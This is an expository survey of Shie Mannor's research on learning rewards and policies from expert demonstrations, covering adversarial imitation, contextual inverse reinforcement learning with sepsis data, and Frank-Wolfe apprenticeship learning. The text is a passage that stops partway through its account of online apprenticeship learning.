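# Shie Mannor's work on learning rewards and policies from demonstrations

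## The problem of learning from an expert without a reward, up to 2017

Shie Mannor is a researcher in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. He works at the Technion in Haifa, where he received his doctorate in 2002, and at Nvidia Research in Tel Aviv. His dblp bibliography, *Shie Mannor*, lists more than 260 conference papers, on subjects including electricity grids and data-centre congestion. A small group of his papers, written with changing co-authors since 2016, covers the case where no reward is specified and the program has only a recording of someone who is good at the task.

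Nir Baram, Oron Anschel and Mannor posted the first of these papers, *Model-based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, in December 2016. With Itai Caspi, they expanded it into *End-to-End Differentiable Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2017), which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*, by Philip Korsunsky, Stav Belogolovsky, Tom Zahavy, Chen Tessler and Mannor, followed in 2019, with a journal version in 2021. Lior Shani, Zahavy and Mannor wrote *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (2021, at AAAI in 2022). Guy Tennenholtz, Assaf Hallak, Gal Dalal, Mannor, Gal Chechik and Uri Shalit wrote *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021, at ICLR in 2022). The latest is *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF* (2024), on reinforcement learning from human feedback, by Yihan Du, Anna Winnicki,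 Dalal, Mannor and R. Srikant. Two of Mannor's papers with Zahavy draw on a related paper, *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (AAAI 2020), which Zahavy wrote with Alon Cohen, Haim Kaplan and Yishay Mansour.

### States, rewards and features

The common setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. For a car on a motorway, the state at each moment could be its lane, its speed and the positions of the cars around it. The driver picks an action, such as steering left or braking, and transition probabilities determine how likely each next state is. The reward is a number assigned to each state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Its value is the total reward it collects on average, with the reward t steps ahead weighted by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1, so that later rewards count for less. Once someone has specified everything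 except the policy, standard algorithms find the best one.

The reward is hard to specify. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) wrote that they could drive competently but could not write down a reward for driving well. They reported that, in practice, engineers tweak the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right.

They made the problem smaller by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Suppose three numbers between 0 and 1 describe a driving state: how fast the car is going, whether it has just hit another car, and whether it is off the road. Stack them into a vector φ(s), and let w hold one weight for each. Then

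r(s) = w·φ(s).

The designer knows φ but not w. The weights do not change over time or with chance, so in the formula for a policy's value they move outside the sum and the average:

V(π) = E[Σ γ^t r(s_t)] = E[Σ γ^t w·φ(s_t)] = w·E[Σ γ^t φ(s_t)] = w·Φ(π).

The vector Φ(π) contains the policy's feature expectations, which are the expected discounted sums of each feature under π. Two policies with the same Φ have the same value under every linear reward, even if their moment-to-moment behavior differs.

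In an invented example with γ = 0.9, a feature that equals 1 at every step adds up to 10. A cautious driver who holds a speed of 0.6 and never crashes or leaves the road has Φ = (6, 0, 0). A reckless driver at full speed, who collides in a fifth of all steps and is off the road in a tenth, has Φ = (10, 2, 1). Under the weights (0.2, −0.6, −0.2), the cautious driver scores 1.2 and the reckless one 0.6. Under (0.6, −0.3, −0.1), they score 3.6 and 5.3. Both sets of weights reward speed and penalise crashes, but they differ in the trade-off between them, which people find hard to state.

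### Cloning, inverse reinforcement learning and apprenticeship

The simplest approach, behavioural cloning, ignores rewards. It treats demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of an expert's states and actions, as labelled examples, and trains a policy by supervised learning to output the expert's action in each state. But each action affects the states that follow. In driving, for example, a small steering error puts the car nearer the verge than the expert ever drove. The policy has no example of what to do there, so its next error is likely to be larger, and the errors compound. For this reason, Ho and Ermon judged in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) that cloning tends to succeed only with large amounts of data.

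Abbeel and Ng had seen something similar on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, where each move had a 30% chance of failing and going in a random direction. One of their comparison programs copied the expert's action wherever it had a recording and moved at random elsewhere. It needed far more demonstrations to approach the expert than their own method, which worked through a reward.

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) reversed the usual problem by starting with optimal behaviour and finding a reward that makes it optimal. This approach, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), is appealing because a reward describes a task compactly and carries over to new situations better than a record of actions does.

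Many rewards fit the same expert behaviour. If w = 0, the reward is zero everywhere and every policy has value w·Φ(π) = 0, so every policy is optimal, including the expert's. The all-zero reward is therefore always a valid answer, as The Gradient's introductory article *Learning from humans* points out. Excluding it still leaves many rewards that fit, since doubling every weight, for example, does not change the ranking of policies. More seriously, an expert driver who never crashes and never leaves the road gives little sign of whether a crash is twice or fifty times as bad as driving onto the verge, and the answer matters when a driver has to choose between them. Ng and Russell dealt with this reward ambiguity by a heuristic. Among the rewards that fit, they preferred one that separates the expert's policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives, but that reward is not necessarily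 the expert's. Even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward, a point that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch repeated in 2021 in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*.

Abbeel and Ng's way out was to stop insisting on the right reward. Apprenticeship learning (AL) looks for a policy that does about as well as the expert under every reward in a given set, so that it does well under the true one, whichever that is. In the form of a game, the aim is

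max over π, min over w in W, of w·Φ(π) − w·Φ_E.

Here Φ_E is the expert's feature expectations, which the learner estimates by averaging over the demonstrations, and W is the set of weights under consideration. The learner picks a policy, and an imagined opponent picks the weights under which that policy compares worst with the expert. If W contains every weight vector of length at most 1, the worst shortfall equals the distance between Φ(π) and Φ_E. If the cautious driver described above were the expert, the reckless driver's worst shortfall would be √(4² + 2² + 1²), about 4.6, under weights that penalise speed, crashes and the verge in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1. If the distance is at most ε, the policy's value is within ε of the expert's under every reward with weights in W.

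The all-zero reward is not a problem here because the opponent gains nothing by choosing it. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm alternates between proposing weights and finding the best policy for them. One version proposes the weights by geometric projection. They proved that the algorithm comes close to the expert's performance without necessarily recovering the expert's reward.

Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator illustrates the difference. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The car's speed was fixed at 25 metres per second, faster than the traffic, so avoiding a collision sometimes meant leaving the road. The learned policies reproduced all five styles, including one whose aim was to hit as many cars as possible, though Abbeel and Ng could judge this only qualitatively because no true reward existed. The weights were a less reliable guide to the driver's motives. In one style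 the driver kept to the middle lane and ignored every other car, but the weights behind the learned policy put a small positive number, 0.0094, on collisions, which would suggest that the driver mildly wanted to crash.

### A classifier in place of the reward

AL with linear rewards has two practical difficulties. Somebody has to choose the features, and if the expert's real reward is not a linear combination of them, matching feature expectations may not produce expert behaviour. Many IRL algorithms also have to solve a full reinforcement learning problem in every iteration.

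Ho and Ermon's method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), avoids both. It rests on a theorem about running IRL and then reinforcement learning on the resulting reward. The theorem assumes that the reward can be any function of state and action, with no penalty for complexity, and that the policy gets a bonus for randomness. Under these conditions, the learned policy visits each state-action pair exactly as often as the expert does, with later visits discounted as usual. An algorithm can therefore match the expert's visit frequencies directly, without learning a reward first.

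Exact matching is hopeless in a large environment, because a finite set of demonstrations misses most state-action pairs. Ho and Ermon therefore borrowed a softer measure of mismatch from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces samples and a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real data. In GAIL the policy takes the place of the first network. It acts in the environment for a while, and its state-action pairs go to the discriminator along with the expert's. The discriminator outputs a number D(s,a) between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that a pair came from the learner, and takes a training step towards better classification. The policy then takes a reinforcement learning step with −log D(s,a) as its reward, which is highest for pairs that pass as the expert's. In symbols, the policy minimises and the discriminator maximises

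E_π[log D(s,a)] + E_E[log(1 − D(s,a))] − λH(π),

where E_π and E_E average over the learner's and the expert's pairs, and H(π) measures how random the policy is. This is close kin to the AL game, with a neural network in the opponent's seat instead of a weight vector.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On the harder ones, it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On the hardest, a walking humanoid with 376 observed quantities, it matched the expert at every dataset size, while cloning never passed 60% of the expert's performance. Cloning needed less data than GAIL on one task, Reacher. GAIL's drawback was that it needed a lot of practice. The humanoid run took 75 million state-action pairs, in 1,500 rounds of 50,000, and Ho and Ermon found that GAIL needed about as much interaction as training the expert from its reward had.

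Baram, Anschel, Caspi and Mannor set out to fix that problem, which they traced to a break in the chain of derivatives. Neural networks learn by backpropagation, which carries the derivative of the final error back through every step of the computation. GAIL's policy outputs a probability distribution and draws an action from it, and the derivative cannot pass through the random draw. GAIL also has no formula for how the environment produces the next state. It therefore has to estimate the gradient from scores, by running the policy and making the actions that scored well more likely. The estimate is correct on average but noisy.

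It also wastes information. A score shows that a pair looks unlike the expert's, while the derivatives of D show which change in the action or the state would make it look more like the expert's. Baram and colleagues describe an expert whose states all lie on one side of a line while the learner's all lie on the other. The discriminator can separate them by position alone, so its derivative with respect to the action is zero. All the useful information is in the derivative with respect to the state, which GAIL discards.

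Their algorithm, model-based GAIL (MGAIL), lets derivatives pass through both the random choice of action and the change of state. For continuous actions, it rewrites the random draw as a = μ(s) + ξσ(s), where the policy computes the mean μ and the spread σ, and the noise ξ is drawn separately, so derivatives can pass through μ and σ. For discrete actions, it uses a smooth approximation to the draw. To handle the states, it trains a forward model f, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The state at step t then becomes a function of earlier actions, and the discriminator's derivative can pass back through f to all of them. If the car is on the verge at step 50, the correction reaches the steering at step 45, a signal that behavioural cloning lacks.

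The phrase "the exact gradient of the discriminator" in the paper's abstract is accurate for the discriminator itself, but the gradient reaches the policy through an approximate forward model, whose errors bias it. In the 2016 preprint, Baram and colleagues had warned that an inaccurate model would make gradients noisy and hinder convergence. By 2017 they had a better forward model, with separate encoders for state and action and a recurrent layer that retains information about earlier states. It gave higher and more stable scores than a plain network.

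They tested MGAIL on all of Ho and Ermon's nine tasks except Reacher. The table shows the average total reward on the five harder tasks, each with the smallest set of demonstrations. The last column shows the score of Ho and Ermon's expert.

| Task | Demonstrations | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | MGAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,670 | 3,571 |
| Walker | 4 | 32 | 4,878 | 6,916 | 6,717 |
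| Half-Cheetah | 4 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,892 | 4,463 |
| Ant | 4 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 4,645 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 10,312 | 9,575 |

The gain over GAIL is large on Walker and Ant and modest elsewhere. Results on Walker also varied much less, with a standard deviation of 115 compared with 2,848 for GAIL. GAIL did slightly better from a single demonstration on Mountain Car and Acrobot, two of the three easy tasks.

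The comparison does not support Baram and colleagues' claim that MGAIL needs less expert data, because the demonstrations differed in length. They took the scores for cloning and GAIL from Ho and Ermon, whose demonstrations held about 50 state-action pairs each, whereas the demonstrations for MGAIL ran to 1,000 steps. Taken at face value, four demonstrations gave GAIL some 200 pairs and MGAIL 4,000. Baram and colleagues also claim that MGAIL needs fewer interactions with the environment. This is plausible given how the method works, but they reported rewards from their experiments and not interaction counts.

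Neither method produces a reusable reward. *Sample-Efficient Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial Nets* (2018) describes what GAIL learns as a surrogate for the similarity between two policies, which is consistent with the formula. When training succeeds, the optimal discriminator D outputs 1/2 on every state-action pair the expert visits, so −log D is constant on those pairs. A constant reward, like the all-zero reward, ranks no policy above another. Away from the expert's states, the demonstrations do not determine D.

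This matters little for a car that will only drive the same road, but if the brakes wear or the road changes, the policy still suits the old conditions, whereas a reward could be used to train a new policy for the new ones. In their survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) give this kind of reuse as a main reason for doing IRL. Within months of the ICML paper, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) used adversarial training for this purpose in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Mannor's next paper in this line also returned to learning rewards, in contextual MDPs, where the reward depends on a property that stays fixed during each episode, such as a patient's age.

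## Learning how a reward changes with context, 2019–2021

A fixed set of reward weights describes one kind of driver. An ambulance driver puts speed first and may leave the road to maintain it, while a bus driver avoids both collisions and leaving the road. An engineer could run IRL once for each vehicle, but hospital patients differ in too many ways for that, and the next patient may resemble none of the earlier ones. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*, Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2019) therefore set out to learn a rule that turns the fixed properties of a case into a reward, so that a program could act well in cases no expert had demonstrated. They called this contextual inverse reinforcement learning (COIRL).

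### One model for many cases

The underlying model came from an earlier paper, *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015), which defined a contextual MDP as a set of MDPs that share their states and actions. A context c determines which MDP applies for a whole episode, including its transition probabilities and reward. One of the paper's examples is blood sugar in diabetic patients, which behaves differently depending on age and gender.

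Adding the patient's age to the state instead would split the model into separate chains with no transitions between them, because a patient of 40 does not become a patient of 70 during a hospital stay. The larger model also generalises worse. Hallak and colleagues focused mainly on hidden contexts, such as the age of a website visitor, which has to be inferred from the pages visited. In COIRL, the learner sees the context but is not given the reward.

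That reward has the form

r_c(s) = c^T W φ(s).

As before, φ(s) lists the k features of a state. The context c is a list of d nonnegative numbers that add up to 1, and W is an unknown table with d rows and k columns. Each row holds the weights of one basic reward, and the context mixes the rows. If the first row describes an ambulance and the second a bus, c = (0.7, 0.3) describes a vehicle that is seven-tenths ambulance. The product c^T W is an ordinary weight vector, like the w of Abbeel and Ng. In the theory, transition probabilities mix in the same way, and the algorithms take them as known.

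Belogolovsky and colleagues learned W rather than a policy that takes the context as an input because a small change in c changes the reward only slightly but can switch the best action in some states. A program that copies actions has to learn all these switches from examples.

### The loss, and one step of learning

Any W defines a reward in context c, and standard algorithms find the best policy for it, π̂_c. The loss is

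L(W) = E_c[c^T W (Φ(π̂_c) − Φ_E(c))],

where E_c averages over contexts and Φ_E(c) is the expert's feature expectations in context c. It measures how far the expert falls short of the best policy according to the reward the learner currently believes in. It is never negative, because π̂_c is the best policy by definition. If it is zero, the expert's behaviour is optimal under the learned reward.

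For a fixed policy, the expression in the brackets is a straight line in W. The loss follows whichever policy's line is highest, and the upper edge of a bundle of straight lines can only bend upwards. The loss is therefore convex, with no false minima where an algorithm could get stuck. It also has corners, where the best policy changes and no derivative exists. Belogolovsky and colleagues use a subgradient instead, which is the slope of any line that touches the loss from below. For a single context it is

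g = c (Φ(π̂_c) − Φ_E(c))^T,

a table that multiplies each entry of the context by each entry of the gap in feature expectations. Subtracting a small multiple of g from W lowers the weight of features that the learner collects more of than the expert does, mostly in the rows that matter in this context.

In an invented example, the features are speed and care. A fast policy has feature expectations (4, 1) and a careful one (1, 4). The true W is the identity, [[1, 0], [0, 1]], so in context c = (0.7, 0.3) the true weights are (0.7, 0.3) and the expert drives fast. The learner starts with W = [[0.5, 0.5], [0, 1]]. Its weights are c^T W = (0.35, 0.65), which give the careful policy 2.95 and the fast one 2.05, so it drives carefully. The gap in feature expectations is (1, 4) − (4, 1) = (−3, 3), and

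g = [[−2.1, 2.1], [−0.9, 0.9]].

A step of size 0.1 gives W = [[0.71, 0.29], [0.09, 0.91]]. The weights become (0.524, 0.476), and the fast policy now scores higher, 2.57 to 2.43.

The learner now behaves like the expert and can learn nothing more from this demonstration, although W is still some way from the identity. This error affects its choices in other contexts. At c = (0.6, 0.4), the expert would still drive fast, but the learner prefers the careful policy by 2.61 to 2.39. A demonstration in that context would change W again. Even unlimited demonstrations might not lead to the identity, because W = [[0.6, 0.4], [0.4, 0.6]] produces the same policy as the identity in every context.

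### What each algorithm asks of the expert

Belogolovsky and colleagues analysed four ways of finding W. Projected subgradient descent takes the step just described and then rescales W. Exponential weights multiplies each entry of W by a factor that depends on g, and keeps the entries positive and summing to 1. Evolution strategies tries hundreds of small random changes to W instead of using g, and moves W in the directions that lower the loss. This takes a lot of computation because each trial requires solving the MDP again.

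These three methods can learn from one recorded demonstration per context because the discounted features along a recording equal the expert's feature expectations on average, and the errors even out over many steps. Cutting the recordings off at a finite length adds a small fixed error.

Mannor and his co-authors adapted the ellipsoid method from work by Amin, Jiang and Singh. It requires an expert to monitor the learner. The method keeps an ellipsoid of candidates for the table W and acts on the one at the centre. Whenever the resulting policy is more than ε worse than the expert's, the expert reveals the correct feature expectations. Under the true W, the expert's policy must score higher than the learner's, which rules out half of the ellipsoid. The method then finds the smallest ellipsoid that contains the remaining half and repeats the process.

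| Method | What the expert supplies | Guarantee, up to constants | Works with a neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected subgradient descent | One demonstration per context | Loss within √(dk/T) of the minimum after T steps | Yes |
| Exponential weights | One demonstration per context | Loss within √(log(dk)/T) of the minimum | No |
| Evolution strategies | One demonstration per context | Loss gap shrinks as 1/√T, with a larger factor | Yes |
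| Ellipsoid | A verdict on every policy, and a correction when it falls short | At most d²k² log(dk/((1−γ)ε)) policies more than ε worse than the expert's | No |

The first three guarantees bound the loss, which depends on the learned reward, so a low loss does not by itself ensure good performance under the true reward. Here too, the all-zero reward has zero loss, and the theorem for subgradient descent does not exclude it, though the rescaling keeps the algorithm away from zero in practice. The ellipsoid guarantee concerns the true reward, because the expert reports every serious failure.

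Few experts could give such verdicts, so Belogolovsky and colleagues also analysed a version in which the expert only objects to single actions and shows what to do from there. This version tolerates experts whose priorities vary slightly, but the number of errors then grows with 1/ε² instead of log(1/ε). Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel later showed in *Contextual Inverse Optimization* (2021) that a learner can sometimes do without the verdicts. In their problem, the learner makes one choice per round and then sees the expert's optimal choice. With their ellipsoid-based algorithm, the total shortfall grows at most with the logarithm of the number of rounds, compared with the square root for earlier methods. The algorithm requires the expert's choices to be free of noise.

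### New contexts without new planning

A learned W gives the reward for a new context immediately, but finding the best policy still means solving an MDP, which may take too long in use. Belogolovsky and colleagues therefore reuse policies from earlier contexts. If only the reward depends on the context, the feature expectations of the stored policies remain valid, and scoring them under the new reward takes one multiplication. In each state, the program picks the action that scores highest under any stored policy. The combined policy is at least as good as each of the stored ones, and its shortfall is at most

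2 φ_max/(1 − γ) × (distance to the nearest stored context),

where φ_max is the largest sum of the absolute entries of Wφ(s), and the distance is the largest difference in any entry of c. The bound is loose. In the speed-and-care example with γ = 0.9, a stored context 0.1 away allows a shortfall of up to 4, when no policy can score above 10. If the transitions change as well, the program can only borrow a policy from a nearby context, with a weaker bound. Neither bound covers errors in W itself.

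### Grid, road and simulated patients

Belogolovsky and colleagues compared COIRL with Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm on a grid of 12 cells, including the context in the state for the projection algorithm. As the number of contexts grew, the projection algorithm took longer per iteration, while COIRL's time per iteration stayed the same. In the end, the projection algorithm matched the expert's actions more often, but COIRL's policies had higher value.

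The driving simulator had three lanes, a slower car to avoid, and features for speed, collisions and leaving the road. On 80 contexts not used in training, all the methods eventually reached the expert's value. The ellipsoid method needed more demonstrations than subgradient descent and evolution strategies, despite its better guarantee, partly because it used each demonstration once while the others reused earlier ones. Exponential weights learned faster than subgradient descent, as expected from the bounds, but the true W in that test had positive entries summing to 1, as exponential weights requires.

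The third test simulated the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors support the blood pressure of sepsis patients with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that constrict the blood vessels. The simulator used the records of 5,366 patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care stays. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) had prepared these records for *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. The context consisted of fixed properties such as age, the states were clusters of changing measurements, and the 25 actions combined five levels of fluids with five of vasopressors. The expert was an optimal policy computed for a W that Belogolovsky and colleagues had fitted to the records.

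COIRL achieved nearly the same value as the expert while often choosing different actions. Behavioural cloning, which also received the context, copied the expert almost perfectly on the training patients but did poorly on new ones until it had much more data. The set-up favoured COIRL, which used the simulator's true transition probabilities, while cloning received a compressed description of them. The expert's reward also had exactly the form that COIRL fits. Results were similar in a second version, where the true reward switched between two sets of weights at a certain age and a neural network replaced c^T W.

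### The hospital records

The last test used real clinicians' decisions, from 14,591 patient trajectories in four-hour steps. The context was the patient's gender, age, weight, coma score, and score for other illnesses, whether the patient was on a ventilator at the start, and whether this was a readmission. The action was one of five vasopressor dose levels. No true reward exists here, so Belogolovsky and colleagues could only count how often each program's dose matched the clinicians' for patients outside its training data. COIRL with a neural network matched in 83.7% of cases, cloning in 73.1%, and linear COIRL in 45.2%.

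The theorems apply to the linear version, which performed worst and varied most between runs. The best result came from a neural network, but it has no theoretical guarantee because the loss is no longer convex.

The learned reward may also reveal little about the clinicians' aims. The network produced 5,005 weights for each patient, one for each of 5,000 states and one for each dose level, so the reward for a dose depended on the patient's fixed properties and not on their current condition. A large bonus for giving no drug would reproduce a habit of withholding it without describing any goal of treatment. The discount factor was 0.7, so a reward 40 hours ahead counted for less than 3% as much as an immediate one. Belogolovsky and colleagues did not report how often clinicians chose the most common dose, so it is unclear how much of the 83.7% a program could reach by always choosing that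 dose.

Belogolovsky and colleagues read the result as a sign that physicians personalise treatment, partly because COIRL had beaten a method without contexts. In *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features*, Lee, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2019) had matched 79% of clinicians' doses by learning a reward, and 80% with an imitation network that also predicted the patient's next state. But their states already included age, gender, weight and readmission, so their programs could personalise too. The two studies also selected patients differently, and their baselines differed widely, with plain imitation scoring 29% for Lee and colleagues and 73.1% for Belogolovsky and colleagues. A fairer test would run COIRL with the context removed, but Belogolovsky and colleagues reported no such run.

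The choice of states also raised the scores. Belogolovsky and colleagues tried many ways of clustering the measurements and preferred those in which clinicians seldom gave the same patient different doses in the same state. They had noticed that clinicians' responses to some measurements looked random, and after consulting doctors they kept five measurements. They also required patients to pass through many different states, so the clustering was not trivial. Still, choosing states this way made the clinicians look more consistent than they may have been, and made their doses easier for both cloning and COIRL to predict.

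Belogolovsky and colleagues sorted patients into five groups and estimated the transition probabilities for each. With 5,000 states and five doses, they had to learn 125,000 distributions from about 8,750 training patients. Another weakness is the four-hour time step, which Jeter and colleagues had criticised in the AI Clinician, an earlier sepsis program. Vasopressors act almost at once, so a patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover with treatment within a single step. The summary of that step can then show a patient with normal pressure who received a vasopressor, and a program could learn from it that patients with normal pressure need the drug.

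### Agreement with clinicians and benefit to patients, 2025–2026

Agreement with clinicians remains a common measure of learned treatment policies. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) reports it for a new method on MIMIC-III, because researchers cannot try out an experimental policy on live patients. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) found that this measure can reveal little about difficult cases. Their system, which recommends the treatment with the lowest predicted risk of death, agreed with clinicians on 90.5% of vasopressor decisions. A statistical estimate from past records also rated its policy better than the clinicians' overall, but that advantage disappeared in cases where the plausible treatments varied widely.

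The same study casts doubt on the assumption that the expert is close to optimal. Sivaraman and colleagues gave 228 critical care physicians descriptions of complex cases, for which five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment. Without AI advice, the physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time. Physicians who saw the system's recommendation and decided for themselves did so 56.3% of the time, though the difference was not statistically significant. Always following the recommendation would have led to an optimal treatment 31.8% of the time.

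*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) had already cited evidence that current dosing of fluids and vasopressors probably harms some patients. If experts consistently make the same mistake, IRL looks for a reward under which that mistake is optimal.

One response is to give better demonstrations more weight. *Hierarchical Apprenticeship Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations with Evolving Rewards* (Islam, Debnath and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to records of students using a tutoring program. Its method predicted students' choices better than methods that treat all demonstrations alike. But it needs a quality score for the demonstrations, and choosing that score is hard for some of the same reasons that specifying a reward is hard.

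Sepsis researchers have mostly used ordinary reinforcement learning on past records. The largest recent example is Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues' *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025), with 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals. Their model recommended the drug vasopressin for 87% of patients, while clinicians gave it to 31%, according to Jason Lesnick's summary for JournalFeed. Patients whose treatment agreed with the model had 19% lower odds of dying in hospital, after statistical adjustment. This association may not be causal, because patients treated as the model advised may have differed from the others in ways the records do not show. Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, in their review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026), call the lack of prospective randomised trials a major barrier to using such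 programs at the bedside.

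## Matching an expert under every candidate reward, 2019–2022

Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and their co-authors learned a reward first and derived the policy from it. Apprenticeship learning aims only to find the policy, and textbooks such as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still present it as a way to avoid reward ambiguity. Zahavy, Mannor and their co-authors studied how much computation, practice and demonstration data apprenticeship learning needs.

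### Two algorithms that keep solving MDPs

Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm starts with any policy and keeps a weighted average of the feature expectations of the policies it has found. In each iteration, it subtracts this average from the expert's feature expectations and uses the difference as reward weights, which rewards features the learner has too little of and penalizes those it has too much of. It solves the MDP for the best policy under those weights, then moves the average in a straight line towards that policy's feature expectations, stopping at the point closest to the expert's. The algorithm outputs a mixed policy, which picks one of the policies at random at the start and follows it throughout. With k features, getting within ε of the expert's feature expectations takes on the order of k/((1−γ)²ε²) iterations, times a logarithmic factor.

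The multiplicative-weights algorithm in Syed and Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* updates its weights after each round as the exponential-weights version of COIRL does, so they stay positive. It then finds the best policy for the new weights. The final mixed policy draws from the policies of all rounds with equal probability. The algorithm needs on the order of log(k)/((1−γ)²ε²) iterations, so adding features increases the number of iterations only slightly.

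The two counts refer to different sets of rewards. Positive weights require the designer to know in advance whether each feature is good or bad, but they allow the learner to beat the expert, because a policy that collects more of every good feature scores higher under every candidate reward. Abbeel and Ng's set also contains weights that penalise all the features, so the learner can do no better than match the expert under that set.

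### The projection algorithm as a known method

Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, treated each policy as a point whose coordinates are its feature expectations. These points form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Its corners are deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state, and mixed policies fill the rest. The task is to find the point in the polytope closest to the expert. Listing every deterministic policy is infeasible, because even a 5 × 5 grid with four moves per cell has 4^25 of them, about 10^15.

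The Frank-Wolfe method, published in 1956, minimises a convex function over such a shape without listing its corners. At each step, it finds the corner furthest in the direction in which the function falls fastest and moves part of the way there. If the function is half the squared distance to the expert, that direction is the expert's position minus the current one. This is the weight vector of the projection algorithm, and the furthest corner is the best policy for those weights. The two methods are therefore the same, and the known analysis of Frank-Wolfe removes the logarithmic factor from Abbeel and Ng's bound.

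Frank-Wolfe can be slow when the target lies on the boundary of the polytope, and any expert who is optimal for some nonzero reward lies there. In an invented example, a household robot can idle, only sweep or only fetch things, with feature expectations (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) respectively. The expert mixes sweeping and fetching equally, which gives (0.5, 0.5). The algorithm starts with idling, 0.71 from the expert. The weights are (0.5, 0.5), so sweeping and fetching earn the same reward. If the algorithm picks sweeping, it moves to (0.5, 0), 0.50 from the expert. The weights are then (0, 0.5), so it moves towards fetching and stops at (0.3, 0.4), 0.22 from the expert.

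The mixture now contains 30% idling, which the expert never does. An ordinary step can only dilute the idling. The third step, towards sweeping, leaves 25% idling and a distance of 0.19. Zahavy and colleagues' version can instead take an "away step", which moves away from the worst policy in the mixture and here cuts idling to 2% and the distance to 0.10. At each iteration, their algorithm takes whichever of the two directions reduces the distance more steeply. The two tie here, and the algorithm breaks ties in favour of the away step. After a fourth step, the distance is 0.012, compared with 0.16 for ordinary steps alone.

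With away steps, the number of iterations grows with log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε². After t steps, half the squared distance is at most its starting value times e^(−ρt), where

ρ = (1−γ)²C²/(8k).

The constant C is the smallest distance between a face of the polytope and the shape formed by the corners not on that face. In the robot example, C is 0.71, the distance from idling to the line between sweeping and fetching.

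The guarantee depends heavily on C, which Zahavy and colleagues did not bound for MDPs in general. With γ = 0.99 and k = 10, each feature sum can be as high as 100, and ρ is 0.00000125 if C is 1 and 0.0125 if C is 100. The table shows how many iterations the guarantees require in the worst case.

| Required distance from the expert | Ordinary steps | Away steps, C = 1 | Away steps, C = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
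| 1 | 400,000 | 9,200,000 | 920 |
| 0.1 | 40,000,000 | 12,900,000 | 1,290 |

If C is 1, away steps have the better guarantee only at high precision. A C of 100 is generous, since a polytope filling the whole cube of possible feature sums would have a C of about 32.

Away steps had a clear advantage on a 5 × 5 grid and in a driving simulator, over ten runs each. Zahavy and colleagues solved the MDPs only approximately in these tests, and the advantage grew as they made the solutions more accurate. They described their method as the first for AL with a logarithmic iteration count. In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (2021), Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues pointed out that Abbeel and Ng's other algorithm, which chooses weights by maximum margin, is also a Frank-Wolfe variant with a logarithmic iteration count. They added that Abbeel and Ng's supplementary material had already suggested the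 link to Frank-Wolfe.

Using fewer iterations does not reduce the number of demonstrations needed. Zahavy and colleagues' bound for estimating the expert's feature expectations to within ε is 2k ln(2k/δ)/ε² demonstrations, where k is the number of features and δ is the chance of failure. For ten features, with sums scaled to lie between −1 and 1, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the bound is about 12,000 demonstrations.

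### Counting mistakes made while learning

A car that learns on a real road pays for its mistakes during training. Shani, Zahavy and Mannor (2021), in *Online Apprenticeship Learning*, therefore measured how well the learner does from its first episode onwards. Their measure is the regret against the expert over K episodes,

Regret(K) = max over r of Σ [V_r(π_E) − V_r(π_k)],

where π_k is the learner's policy in episode k, and V_r is the value under reward r. Since nobody has specified the reward, the comparison uses the one that makes the learner's whole history look worst.

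They also wanted to avoid solving an MDP in every iteration, as both older algorithms do. (In their introduction, they swap the authors of those two algorithms, but their later account is correct.) Their method, OAL, makes one small change to the policy and one to the reward after each episode:

new π(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) · exp(η Q(s,a))

new r(s,a) = r(s,a) + η′ (d_E(s,a) − d(s,a)), clipped to between 0 and 1.

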